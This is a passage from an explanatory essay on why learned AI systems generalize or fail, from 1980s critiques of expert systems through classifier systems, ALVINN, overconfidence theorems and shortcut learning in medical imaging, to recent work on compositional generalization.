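| Parnas: some tasks have no human experts to copy | No | The objection lapses, because training needs known answers and not experts' rules | Somebody must still know the right answers for the training cases |
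| Parnas: nobody can test missile defence realistically or correct it in use | No | Nothing | All of it, and realistic training examples are missing too |
| Thompson: designers must characterize every relevant circumstance in advance | Yes | The examples only have to include or resemble the circumstances that matter | Rare circumstances may resemble nothing in the examples |
| Thompson: people cannot correct the mistakes through use | No | Nothing | All of it, for jobs that allow no second chance |
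| Ornstein and colleagues: nobody can write common sense down, so surprises cause anomalous reactions | Yes | Nobody has to write it down | Somebody has to test whether the system has learned enough |
| Ornstein and colleagues: there may be no way for anyone to decide reliably in the time available | No | Nothing | All of it |
| Eastport Study Group, in reply: loosely connected parts contain errors and allow testing piece by piece | No, but an unforeseen case that affects every part defeats it | Networks trained on the same examples may share the same gaps | The parts have to fail independently |
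| Parnas in 2017: heuristic programs may fail in unusual situations, and nobody may notice | Yes | Nothing, since he had learned systems in mind | All of it, to the extent that such systems do fail without warning |

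## Was learning already proposed as a remedy at the time?

Researchers were already proposing learning as a cure for brittleness while the critics of the military programmes were still writing. In 1976 John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, described a program that finds its own if-then rules, and by 1978 he and Judith Reitman had a version running. His 1986 paper *Escaping Brittleness* offered the design as an answer to the complaint that expert systems were brittle. The same year, *Parallel Distributed Processing*, by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and colleagues, argued that networks of simple units degrade gracefully. Both proposals rested more on argument than on testing, and a learned system did not steer a real vehicle until a few years later.

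### Rules that compete

Holland kept if-then rules but had his programs, called learning classifier systems, start with random rules and improve them by trial and error. Bull describes the standard version in *Learning Classifier Systems*. The program receives each situation as a string of 0s and 1s, which might stand for sensor readings. A rule's condition is a string of the same length that can also contain the wildcard #, so the condition 1#1 matches both 101 and 111.

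Several rules usually match an input at once, and they compete by bidding. A rule's bid is a small constant times its fitness (a running score of how useful it has been) times the share of its condition that isn't wildcards. If the constant is 0.1, a general rule with the condition 1## and a fitness of 60 bids 0.1 × 60 × 1/3 = 2. A narrow rule with the condition 101 and a fitness of only 30 bids 0.1 × 30 × 1 = 3, so it is more likely to determine the response to 101. Only the general rule matches the input 110. General rules therefore act as defaults, and narrow ones handle the exceptions.

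Rewards often arrive several steps after the action that led to them. Holland handled this delay with a method he called the bucket brigade. Each winning rule gives its bid to the rules that won on the step before, and any reward from outside goes to the rule that acted last. If success takes three steps, only the third rule gains the first time. But its fitness has now risen, so next time it bids more, and the second rule receives that larger bid. After enough repetitions, some of the credit reaches the rule that started the sequence.

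The program makes new rules by picking two existing rules as parents, favouring those with high fitness, then cutting both at the same place and swapping the ends. For example, cutting 11#0 and 0#01 in the middle gives 1101 and 0##0. The program also occasionally changes a character at random. The offspring replace existing rules, usually weak ones.

Holland thought competition made this design robust. *Adaptive Computation* (Forrest and Mitchell, 2016), an article on his legacy, quotes his claim that it gives a system "a graceful way of handling perpetual novelty." Strong old rules outbid new ones in familiar situations, so experiments do no harm there. When a situation is unfamiliar, no strong rule applies and a new rule can win.

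David Goldberg applied learning to gas pipeline control in 1983, two years before Parnas resigned from the missile defence panel. His program received hourly readings such as flow rates and pressures, and it had to work out whether the pipe was leaking and set the inflow. According to Bull, it became an effective controller with only 60 rules, after about 1,000 days of simulated operation.

The pipeline test shows that Holland's classifier system can recover from a surprise without a programmer, which MYCIN could not do. But it recovers by acting, getting a poor result and adjusting, so it doesn't help with the first surprise, or in a job like missile defence that allows no second try. In a later simplification by Stewart Wilson, the first response can even be random. When no rule matches the input, Wilson's program creates one that does and gives it a random action, whereas MYCIN would have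 printed "unrecognized response".

Bull reports that users also struggled to get the performance Holland had envisaged from his full design, and most later applications used Wilson's simpler versions from the 1990s. Forrest and Mitchell add that other methods of learning from reward are now more popular for practical control, though the bucket brigade anticipated some of those methods' main ideas. Still, Holland's design was a counterexample for anyone who blamed brittleness on if-then rules as such, since nobody had written its rules by hand.

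### Damaged parts and unfamiliar cases

Rumelhart, McClelland and colleagues gave up explicit rules. Their networks consist of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of different strengths, and they learn by adjusting those strengths. The researchers expected such networks to degrade gracefully, partly because brains do. As more of the brain is damaged, a person's abilities usually decline gradually, and no single neuron seems essential. By contrast, a conventional program with one broken instruction fails completely whenever it reaches that instruction.

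In one of their examples, four input units represent how a rose looks, and four output units represent how it smells. The look of a rose is the pattern +1, −1, −1, +1. Each output unit multiplies each input by a connection strength of 0.25 or −0.25 and adds the results. The connection strengths are chosen so that the four results have the same sign and add up to +1 or −1, whichever the stored smell requires. If one input unit is destroyed, each output shrinks to 0.75 in size but keeps the correct sign, so the network still produces the smell of a rose, but more faintly.

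The arithmetic is the same whether the unit has failed or a shadow hides that part of the flower. The network still works in both cases, and Rumelhart and McClelland's group rightly counted its tolerance of damage and of incomplete input as advantages over a program that needs an exact match.

But suppose the network receives a different flower that shares only three of the rose's four features. Three contributions push each output towards the rose's smell and one pushes against it, which leaves 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Every output still has the same sign as for a rose, whatever the new flower smells like. A rose with one faulty reading would give exactly the same numbers, so the property that lets the network recall the right smell despite the fault also makes it wrong about the new flower.

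The outputs are at half strength, which might serve as a warning, and a pattern that matches the rose in only two features produces no output. But a user can't tell from a half-strength output whether the flower is new or the reading is bad, and if a later stage of the program picks the closest known smell, the user loses even that warning.

Their group recognized that a network's generalizations could be wrong. Another of their networks stored facts about 27 members of two fictional gangs, including each man's age, education and occupation. When they removed the occupation of a man called Lance, the network filled in "burglar" because the men most like him were burglars, and nothing marked the answer as a guess. The answer happened to be correct, but they noted that it didn't have to be.

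People in the 1980s who said that neural networks degrade gracefully had evidence from damaged networks and from incomplete or corrupted versions of familiar patterns. Their evidence did not cover cases unlike anything in training, which is where critics said expert systems failed. We learn very little about how a network will handle an unfamiliar input from the fact that it still works after losing a tenth of its units. MYCIN, an expert system, had also tolerated missing and mistaken data quite well.

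### What a learner already has to know

Lenat and colleagues doubted that learning alone could remedy brittleness. They concluded that "the more we know, the more we can learn," because people rarely learn anything from scratch. Instead, people find something similar that they already know and record the differences. A child who asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car is learning this way, but from a poor comparison. A program that knows almost nothing has little to compare new things with. Decades of work on learning programs, some of it Lenat's own, had convinced the team that this is why such programs have trouble "scaling up."

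That claim is about how much a learner needs to know, and it doesn't imply that people have to type the knowledge in, as the Cyc project set out to do. Lenat's team had good reason to dismiss the idea that a program could start with little knowledge and learn from a few examples. But a program might first learn broadly and then use what it had learned for the next task.

*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argues that the attempt to write down common sense was failing because everyday know-how may have no underlying theory. Neural networks did not need such a theory. The brothers thought the approach was getting "a deserved chance to fail," and *Parallel Distributed Processing* had sold six thousand copies on its first day.

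The brothers expected generalization to be a problem. Everybody agreed that a useful network must treat new inputs the way it treats examples of the same type, but the brothers asked what counts as the same type. Given 2, 4, 8, most people double the last number and continue with 16, but 14 also follows a rule that fits every number shown, with gaps of 2, 4 and then 6. People mostly agree about which continuation is natural, but nothing guarantees that a network will produce the same one. If it gives an odd answer to a new case, one could say that it failed to generalize, or equally that it had been using a different definition of the type all along.

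Designers can respond by restricting the kinds of pattern the network can learn. With enough examples, only one permitted pattern will fit them all, and the network will generalize as its designer wants. The brothers reply that the good judgement in such a network belongs to the designer, who supplied it for one context, and that the network will lack the common sense to adapt to another.

This account of how the failure arises seems right, and it explains why the failure can stay hidden, since a network with the wrong idea of the type can be right on every example anybody has tried. The brothers go much further, suggesting that a network might need the brain's size, architecture and starting connections to share people's sense of a reasonable generalization, and that a network learning from its own experience would also require humanlike needs, emotions and a vulnerable body. But a user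 needs the network to agree with people on the cases that come up, and two very different mechanisms can agree on those. The brothers did not measure how often this happens, which is an empirical question.

### The tanks and the weather

In 1992 they told a story in which the Army trained an early neural network to recognize tanks partly hidden in the woods, using photographs of the woods with and without tanks. The network correctly sorted some photographs that the researchers had held back from training. To make sure, the researchers took more pictures, and the network could not sort them at all. Eventually someone noticed that all the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy day, and that the network had learned to recognize shadows.

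People still tell this story in lectures and textbooks, but it probably never happened. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected dozens of versions and found no original report behind any of them. The versions are set in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the 1991 Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. The difference between the photos that the network learned is clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed, and in many versions the tanks were photographed on the cloudy day instead of the sunny one. The Dreyfus brothers themselves called the story a "legend" in a 1992 essay, but Hubert Dreyfus dropped the word when he retold it in a book the same year.

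In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a layered recognition program to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in an email that the tank story came from him. He recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, about a network that detected tanks. He had suggested at the talk that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones, but his email did not say that anyone had checked.

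Branwen infers that Fredkin was listening to a talk about the Philco-Ford work, and that his question turned into a finding as people repeated it. If so, his suspicion was probably wrong, because the project's processing extracted edges and discarded overall brightness. But the link between the talk and the project is a reconstruction. The record contains only one person's question and another's recollection of success, and because the Army classified the reports, the lack of a published failure is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

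The story's warning about testing is still valid. Testing a network on half the photographs, held back from training, shows whether it has merely memorized the other half, but not whether it relies on the weather, because both halves were taken on the same two days.

### ALVINN on the road

A documented case of nearly the same fault comes from the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University that carried cameras and computers. DARPA, whose 1983 plan had called for a self-driving land vehicle, paid for most of it. Other researchers had written programs to steer the van before Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to do so.

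*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes the first version of the Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, which took images from a camera and a laser range finder and produced a steering direction. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads in varied weather and light. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in snow, rain, sun and cloud, at up to 1.8 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. But a computer needed about six hours to draw the pictures, and scenes of multilane or off-road driving would have been far too complicated to draw.

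By 1990 Pomerleau had a simpler network and a better way to train it, which *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains in detail. The program shrinks each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, giving 960 inputs. These feed five hidden units, which lie between input and output and feed 30 output units arranged in a row from sharp left to sharp right. Activity across the row forms a peak, and the van steers in the direction indicated by the peak's centre. The whole network has about 5,000 connections.

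A person trained it by driving the van at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes. Each image was an input, and the person's steering at that moment was the right answer.

Simply training the network on a person's driving fails in two ways. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network gets no examples of how to recover after drifting off it. And if training ends on a long straight stretch, the network loses its ability to take curves. Pomerleau therefore had the computer shift and rotate each image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres out of position or pointing up to 6 degrees off course, and adjust the correct steering direction to match. He also kept a store of 200 examples, in which new ones replaced old ones with similar steering directions, so a straight road could not displace all the examples of curves.

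The designers still had to foresee that the van would sometimes drift and add examples of drifting, though they did not have to work out what a road looks like.

Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt access road, a paved bicycle path, a two-lane suburban street and a two-lane highway with painted lines. Other networks used laser images to follow roads in total darkness and avoid obstacles. They drove for up to half a mile, until they reached a dead end or a difficult intersection. They also handled stretches of the same road that were not used in training, in a variety of weather.

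ALVINN drove the Navlab at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, which Pomerleau says was more than twice as fast as any other system had driven it using sensors. The other systems included one that followed roads by colour and one that relied on explicit models of a road. For each new kind of road, ALVINN needed another short period of training, whereas a programmer taking the traditional approach had to decide which features mattered, write code to detect them and write more code to turn their positions into a steering direction. By comparison, DARPA had described a crash effort of several days to reprogram a radar.

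This is the best comparison from the period between learned and programmed systems doing the same job on the same machine, but it covers only speed and effort. ALVINN could process 25 images a second, largely because a small network needs little calculation. Pomerleau reports no error count for the programmed systems and no test of both kinds of system on a road that neither was built for, so the result does not show that ALVINN was less brittle.

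One of his own tests suggests that it could be quite brittle. He trained a network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along the right-hand side. It learned easily and drove well in that direction. When he turned the van around, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. He examined the hidden units and found that the network had only weak detectors for the road and had been steering mostly by the ditch, which was now on the left. The weak detectors barely kept the van on the road.

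ALVINN relied on the ditch much as the tank detector supposedly relied on the weather. The ditch was a real clue in every training image, but it stopped working when conditions changed in a way that any driver would have found trivial. The failure also supports the Dreyfus brothers' argument, since the network judged the similarity of two road views differently from a person. The failure was at least visible, because people riding in the van could feel it swerve.

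Pomerleau concluded that training should cover enough variety to make such passing clues useless. But he had also found it more efficient to train several specialized networks than one network for everything, so the van needed a way to select which one steered. He combined a road-following network with an obstacle-avoiding one using a hand-written rule: the road follower steered unless the other network output a sharp turn. To choose between networks for different roads, the van needed a way to detect which of them could not handle the current road.

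### Recognizing an unfamiliar road

Pomerleau's solution, which he presented in 1992 in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, was to make each network reconstruct its input image. He added a second set of outputs to the steering network, one for each pixel, and trained the network both to steer as the person had steered and to reproduce the image. All the information has to pass through a handful of hidden units, far too few to carry 960 separate pixel values, so they come to encode features that recur in the training images, such as the position of the road's edges. The network can therefore reproduce a familiar road closely, but it garbles an unfamiliar one because the hidden units have no way to represent it.

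The program scores the match with a correlation coefficient. If I is the input image and R the reconstruction, it multiplies them pixel by pixel and averages the products, subtracts the product of the two images' average values, and divides by the product of their standard deviations:

ρ(I, R) = (mean of I×R − mean of I × mean of R) / (σ_I × σ_R)

The correlation ρ is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated images. Pomerleau defined the reconstruction error as 1 − ρ. He preferred correlation to a pixel-by-pixel distance because correlation ignores differences in overall brightness and contrast, which can vary even on a familiar road.

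He tested the idea on a quarter-mile drive that began on a one-lane road, passed an intersection and ended on a two-lane street. The network had trained only on one-lane road. At each point he measured how far the network's steering differed from a person's, and compared that steering error with the reconstruction error. The two errors were strongly correlated (0.92). Both were low on the one-lane road. At the intersection and on the two-lane street, the reconstructions looked much less like the input, and the steering was wrong.

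A network trained on two-lane roads showed the reverse pattern, with high reconstruction error on the one-lane stretch and low error on the wider street. The van could therefore run several networks at once and steer by whichever one reconstructed the scene best. It handled one-, two- and four-lane roads this way without anyone switching networks. The program also slowed the van when the reconstruction got worse. Because reconstruction error compares each network's output with the scene rather than with the other networks, it could also show that none of them was suitable.

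Pomerleau's system learned from examples, but he did not assume that learning had solved the problem McCarthy complained about, that programs usually don't recognize their own limitations. He begins from the premise that no single network can handle every possible input, and answers McCarthy's complaint directly by saying that a network should ideally report how likely its answer is to be correct.

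The figure of 0.92 needs some care, however, because it comes from one short drive with an abrupt change in the middle. Any measure that was low on the first part and high on the second would correlate strongly with the steering error, even if it could not pick out the worse moments within either part. Pomerleau had so far tried the method only on driving, and he explained that it works because the network has few hidden units and trains on a narrow range of scenes. The journal version, *Reliability Estimation for Neural Network Based Autonomous Driving* (Pomerleau, 1994), also limits the technique to a restricted class of networks. A much larger network might reproduce an unfamiliar road well and still steer badly on it, which is one reason later researchers had to find other ways to detect unfamiliar inputs.

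The score also measures whether a scene looks familiar, not whether the answer is right. On the dirt road, it might well have raised an alarm when the ditch changed sides. But if it were added to the tank detector of the legend, it would probably miss the error when the network was shown a sunny wood with no tank. The network has seen plenty of sunny woods, so it would probably redraw the scene quite accurately and still report a tank.

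## Why might a learned system cope where a rule fails, and when does it not?

A classifier with one input is enough to show how a learned system can handle a case that a written rule misses, and how it can be confidently wrong. Suppose a program must sort objects into two kinds, A and B, using one measurement, x. The A's its builders know about measure around −1, and the B's around +1.

One builder writes a rule: answer B if x is between 0.5 and 1.5, answer A if x is between −1.5 and −0.5, and otherwise print "no match". Another builder fits a curve to labelled examples. The fitted program gives the probability that an object is a B as

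P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

and answers B whenever this is above 50 percent. The probability is 50 percent at x = 0 and 88 percent at x = 1.

Now an object measures 1.6. The rule prints "no match" because 1.6 is just past a limit somebody chose. The fitted program classifies the object as B with 96 percent confidence. If the object is a slightly unusual B, the fitted program is right, and the rule failed because it was brittle.

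The next object measures 10 and is neither an A nor a B. The rule prints "no match" again, which this time is the best possible output. The fitted program labels the object B with near certainty, which is a silent error. Its curve continues in the direction set by the examples, which is why it got the object at 1.6 right and this one wrong.

The confidence measures how much better B fits than A, so it is higher at 1.6 than at 1, where B's are most common, and higher still at 10, where nobody has ever found a B. The formula would be right if the two kinds were equally common, their measurements followed bell curves centered on −1 for A and +1 for B with a standard deviation of 1, and nothing else existed. An object at 10 would then be a B. But the assumption that everything is an A or a B is false.

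The rule does badly in that same world because it prints "no match" for 56 percent of objects, including the clearest B's. It is right about 86 percent of the rest. The fitted program answers every time and is right 84 percent of the time.

Written rules can also fail silently, as MYCIN's did. Suppose the first builder changes the rule to "B if x is above 0, otherwise A". Like the fitted program, the new rule is right about the object at 1.6 and silently wrong about the object at 10. The original rule stopped at 10 because its region for B had an outer edge, which the new rule removes.

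A learned program can have edges too. In a radial basis function network, each class's score is a sum of bumps, each centered on a point and falling toward zero away from it. Suppose training gives class A the score 4e^(−(x+1)²) and class B the score 4e^(−(x−1)²). The program converts these scores to probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

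| Object | Original rule | Changed rule | Fitted curve: P(B) | Fitted bumps: P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | B | B | 88% | 98% |
| x = 1.6 | no match | B | 96% | 94% |
| x = 3 | no match | B | 99.8% | 52% |
| x = 10 | no match | B | almost 100% | 50% |

The bumps handle 1.6 well and show no preference at 10, so the shape of the region where a program answers B matters, as well as whether a person wrote the program or a computer learned it. But the bumps are nearly useless at 3, where the object might be a very unusual B or something else entirely. They also give 50 percent at both x = 0 and x = 10, so a user could not tell whether an object was halfway between the two familiar kinds or unlike either.

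### How much continuity guarantees

The fitted curve has the property that Parnas said software lacks, since a small change in the input never changes the probability much. A Lipschitz bound makes this precise. A function f has the Lipschitz bound C if, for any two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C × |x − y|

so the output never changes by more than C times the change in the input. The curve is steepest at x = 0, where its slope is 0.5, so C is 0.5. If an engineer tests the program at 1.5 and at 1.7, the probability anywhere in between is within 5 percentage points of a tested value.

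Parnas's engineer could reason the same way about a beam, but the guarantee does not extend to the program's final answer, which still jumps. At x = −0.01 the probability of B is 49.5 percent and the answer is A, while at x = 0.01 it is 50.5 percent and the answer is B. Anything that acts on the answer alone still has a threshold. A smooth function can also be wrong, as this one is about the object near x = 10, where the curve is almost perfectly flat.

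Most neural networks compute continuous functions up to the final choice of a label, but it is hard to find a useful bound on how much a change in the input can change the output. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, show that calculating the smallest valid bound exactly is NP-hard even for two layers, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every such network. A simpler method is to calculate a bound for each layer and multiply them, but the product can be too large to be useful. If each of 50 layers could triple a difference, the product would be about 7 × 10²³.

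*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compared this upper bound with the steepest slope found at actual training photographs. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger, which is too large to rule out anything an engineer would worry about. Vision transformers, a newer design, have no theoretical upper bound.

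The slopes Khromov and Singh measured are more reassuring than the bounds. In a small example with two inputs, they sampled a million points and found a steepest slope of 144, close to the 136 at the training points and far below the upper bound of 389. When they blended the photographs at which another image classifier was steepest, the slopes did not double. So near its examples, a network probably behaves more like Parnas's beam than like a program full of thresholds. But the engineer has only measurements to rely on, and in the two-input example the output changed fastest near the boundary between classes, where a small change can alter the answer.

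### High confidence far from the training data

Much larger networks can behave like the fitted curve at x = 10. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks of ReLU units, each of which outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise.

A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class's score changes linearly with the input. Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the leading class and the others keeps growing, and softmax turns that gap into a probability that approaches 100 percent.

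The proof requires that no two classes' scores respond to the input in exactly the same way in that outer region, which is almost always true of a trained network. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so the theorem does not directly cover photographs, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. However, Hein and colleagues cite earlier reports of networks that were highly confident about images unlike their training data.

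Where the theorem applies, adjusting the outputs afterwards does not help. A common correction for overconfidence divides every score by a constant. In the example, dividing by 2 lowers the confidence for the unusual B at 1.6 from 96 to 83 percent, but the confidence for the object at 10, which is neither, is still 99.995 percent. A program that abstained below 90 percent would then reject the unusual B and accept the other object.

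Hein and colleagues instead added noise images to the training data and penalized the network for being confident about them. This lowered its confidence on noise and also on photographs from unrelated collections, while its accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

Later researchers changed the network itself. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) presents a model whose probabilities become nearly equal far from its examples. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) average over many plausible settings of the network's numbers instead of only the best one. They prove that averaging over just the last layer is enough to prevent unlimited confidence. For example, suppose the slope in the fitted curve is uncertain and follows a bell curve around 2 with a standard deviation of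 2. About 16 percent of the possible slopes are then negative, which makes A more likely when x is large. The average probability of B therefore stays below about 84 percent, however large x gets.

But 84 percent is still far too high for an object that is neither an A nor a B. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same three researchers acknowledge that such averaging can leave a network overconfident far from the training data. They add components whose uncertainty grows faster with distance, which makes the network as uncertain as possible in that region. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) add an extra class whose score exceeds all the others far from the data. This class is in effect a learned version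 of "no match".

These repairs mostly deal with distance from familiar examples, but an unfamiliar object's features may be close to those of familiar ones by the time they reach the last layer. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, points out that averaging over the last layer ignores uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute. If those layers give a strange object the same features as an ordinary B, the last layer will classify it as a B with the same confidence.

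Hein's theorem also describes many current networks less well than it described those of 2018, because many now include layer normalization, a step that rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) study idealized, infinitely wide networks that predict a number. They prove that one such step keeps the expected output within a fixed limit however extreme the input, whereas without it some training sets make the output grow without limit. But a classifier can still be very confident when its scores are limited. With two classes, softmax gives a probability of 99.3 percent to the one whose score is just 5 points higher.

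Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight image and text datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended to drift towards the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. With ten equally common classes, that guess would be a 10 percent probability for each. Unfamiliar inputs matched the patterns in the network's weights less well, so their signal shrank from layer to layer until the network's constant terms mostly determined the output.

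This is compatible with Hein's theorem, which is about numbers growing without limit, because Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of images while keeping their brightness ordinary. In the toy example, an object with none of the features of either kind might measure near x = 0, rather than 10, and so get 50 percent. Kang and colleagues could not say exactly when the drift occurs or how far it goes, so a user cannot count on it as a warning.

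### Shortcut learning

A learned system can also fail on an input that looks ordinary. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of modern networks happen because the network relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the cases it meets later. The story of the tank detector that learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks is a legend, but researchers have documented shortcuts in networks that read chest X-rays.

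Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of Indiana hospitals to train and test models. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

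The likely reason is that 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of those from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at any of them, scored 0.861. A network could tell the two sources apart, since one that Zech and colleagues trained to identify them was right for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from each. When they tested the pneumonia network on one source at a time, so that recognizing the source could not help, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

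They then tested the explanation by choosing training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. When the rates at the two sources were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training sources. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one source as at the other, the network scored higher on the pooled X-rays but not in Indiana.

Indiana supplied only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the 0.815 is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval, 0.745 to 0.885). Zech and colleagues also could not rule out other differences between the hospitals. The experiment with chosen rates is stronger evidence because they changed the suspected cause and kept the hospitals the same.

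Using the hospital as a cue was correct by the standard applied in training, because an X-ray from Mount Sinai was more likely to show pneumonia. A physician who knew the figures might reasonably have used them too. The cue became a shortcut only when the network was applied to X-rays from Indiana, where its output would have looked the same as before. An expert would be unlikely to dictate a rule that diagnoses pneumonia from the hospital's name, and if one did, someone reading the rules could find it.

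Testing at another hospital exposed this shortcut, but such tests will not expose every shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave and colleagues found that networks built like those in recent studies owed most of their performance to shortcuts, partly because the X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from separate collections. They warn that the same shortcut may also work on the outside test data, allowing the network to pass. A more recent paper on chest X-rays, *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, still treats high accuracy from the wrong cues as a major concern in medical imaging.

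*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when a network will take a shortcut. It treats learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total number of bits is the length of the rule plus, for each example, the bits needed to make up for the rule's inaccuracy.

Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from land birds. A rule based on the background takes 100 bits to describe and wastes half a bit per photograph. A rule based on the bird's anatomy takes 1,000 bits and wastes a tenth of a bit per photograph. The background rule uses fewer bits in total for up to 2,250 photographs, and the anatomy rule uses fewer beyond that. Now suppose a third rule also identifies which collection each photograph came from and uses patterns in that collection. It takes 10,000 bits to describe and wastes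 none, so it uses the fewest bits in total above 90,000 photographs, but it may fail on photographs from a new collection.

In this theory, more data first removes a simple shortcut and can later introduce a complicated one. Marty and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits to which they had added colours and watermarks as unreliable cues. The networks switched cues at training-set sizes close to those the theory predicted (correlation 0.976). The images were partly artificial, and the theory assumes that each rule uses entirely separate cues, which is rarely true of real problems. Still, it suggests that more X-rays from the same two sources would not have stopped the pneumonia network from relying on the source, because knowing the source improved its predictions on those X-rays, though adding X-rays from many more hospitals might have.

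### What broad training adds

Some explanations of why large networks generalize also rely on a preference for simple rules. A network with millions of adjustable numbers can fit its training examples in countless ways, many of them useless on new cases. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that training favours the simpler solutions among those that fit, and that long-standing theory can explain the result rigorously. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) disagrees, arguing that the classical proofs connect generalization with the simplicity of a whole class of models, and that nobody has an equivalent proof for the simplicity of the one model that training finds.

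Training on broad data can also help by leading a network to represent things as combinations of parts. Suppose a network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the list for a red square is a list for "red" plus a list for "square". The list for a blue circle then equals the list for a blue square plus the list for a red circle, minus the list for a red square. The network can therefore handle a blue circle correctly even if its training data contained none.

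*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proves that, given this additive structure, training on two combinations for each colour and each shape is enough to get all the others right. In the paper's experiments, networks developed the structure only when the training images covered many different combinations, and adding more images of the same combinations did not help. The same researchers prove a rough converse in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026). If simple weighted sums of a network's numbers reliably identify every combination after training on only some, the network must have this structure. CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned web images, and other large image models have it only in part. Models with more of it do better on unseen combinations.

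Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can work out a new task from examples in the prompt. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) gave small transformers up to 50 inputs and answers and asked them to predict the next answer. Each task was a hidden set of ten weights, which can be pictured as a direction in ten-dimensional space. Training covered only directions within a chosen angle of a fixed one. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformers did well only on tasks within the training range, but above it they did about equally well in every direction.

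This change from a specialized solution to a general one was abrupt, but the general one needed very broad training. In ten dimensions, the directions within 120 degrees of a fixed one make up about 94 percent of all directions. On familiar kinds of task, however, the specialized transformers needed fewer examples than a standard statistical method. Azizian and Hasan, in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), prove that the choice of training tasks involves a similar trade-off between robustness to distribution shift and the number of examples a new task requires.

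Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove which new tasks a much simplified transformer can solve. It can solve any weighted sum of its training tasks, even if no similar sum occurred in training. If some training tasks depend only on temperature and others only on humidity, it can solve a task that depends on both, but not one that depends on wind. A full transformer may need more than this. When Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on their narrowest range of directions, the transformers failed outside that range, even though weighted sums of the directions in it could produce every other direction.

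Image generators show a similar limit. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, to draw circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. For radii between the training values, the models drew the right size 96.8 percent of the time. Outside the training range, accuracy fell to 51.5 percent, and the models failed consistently at 27 pixels and above. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference.

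They also trained ten models to draw arrows at angles from 45 to 315 degrees, changing only the random starting point. All ten were accurate within that range. Outside it, four remained accurate at every angle, three made moderate errors, and three were more than 30 degrees off near the angle farthest from the training range. The training examples did not determine how the models would behave outside that range, much as the Dreyfus brothers had argued that the numbers 2, 4, 8 do not determine how the series continues.

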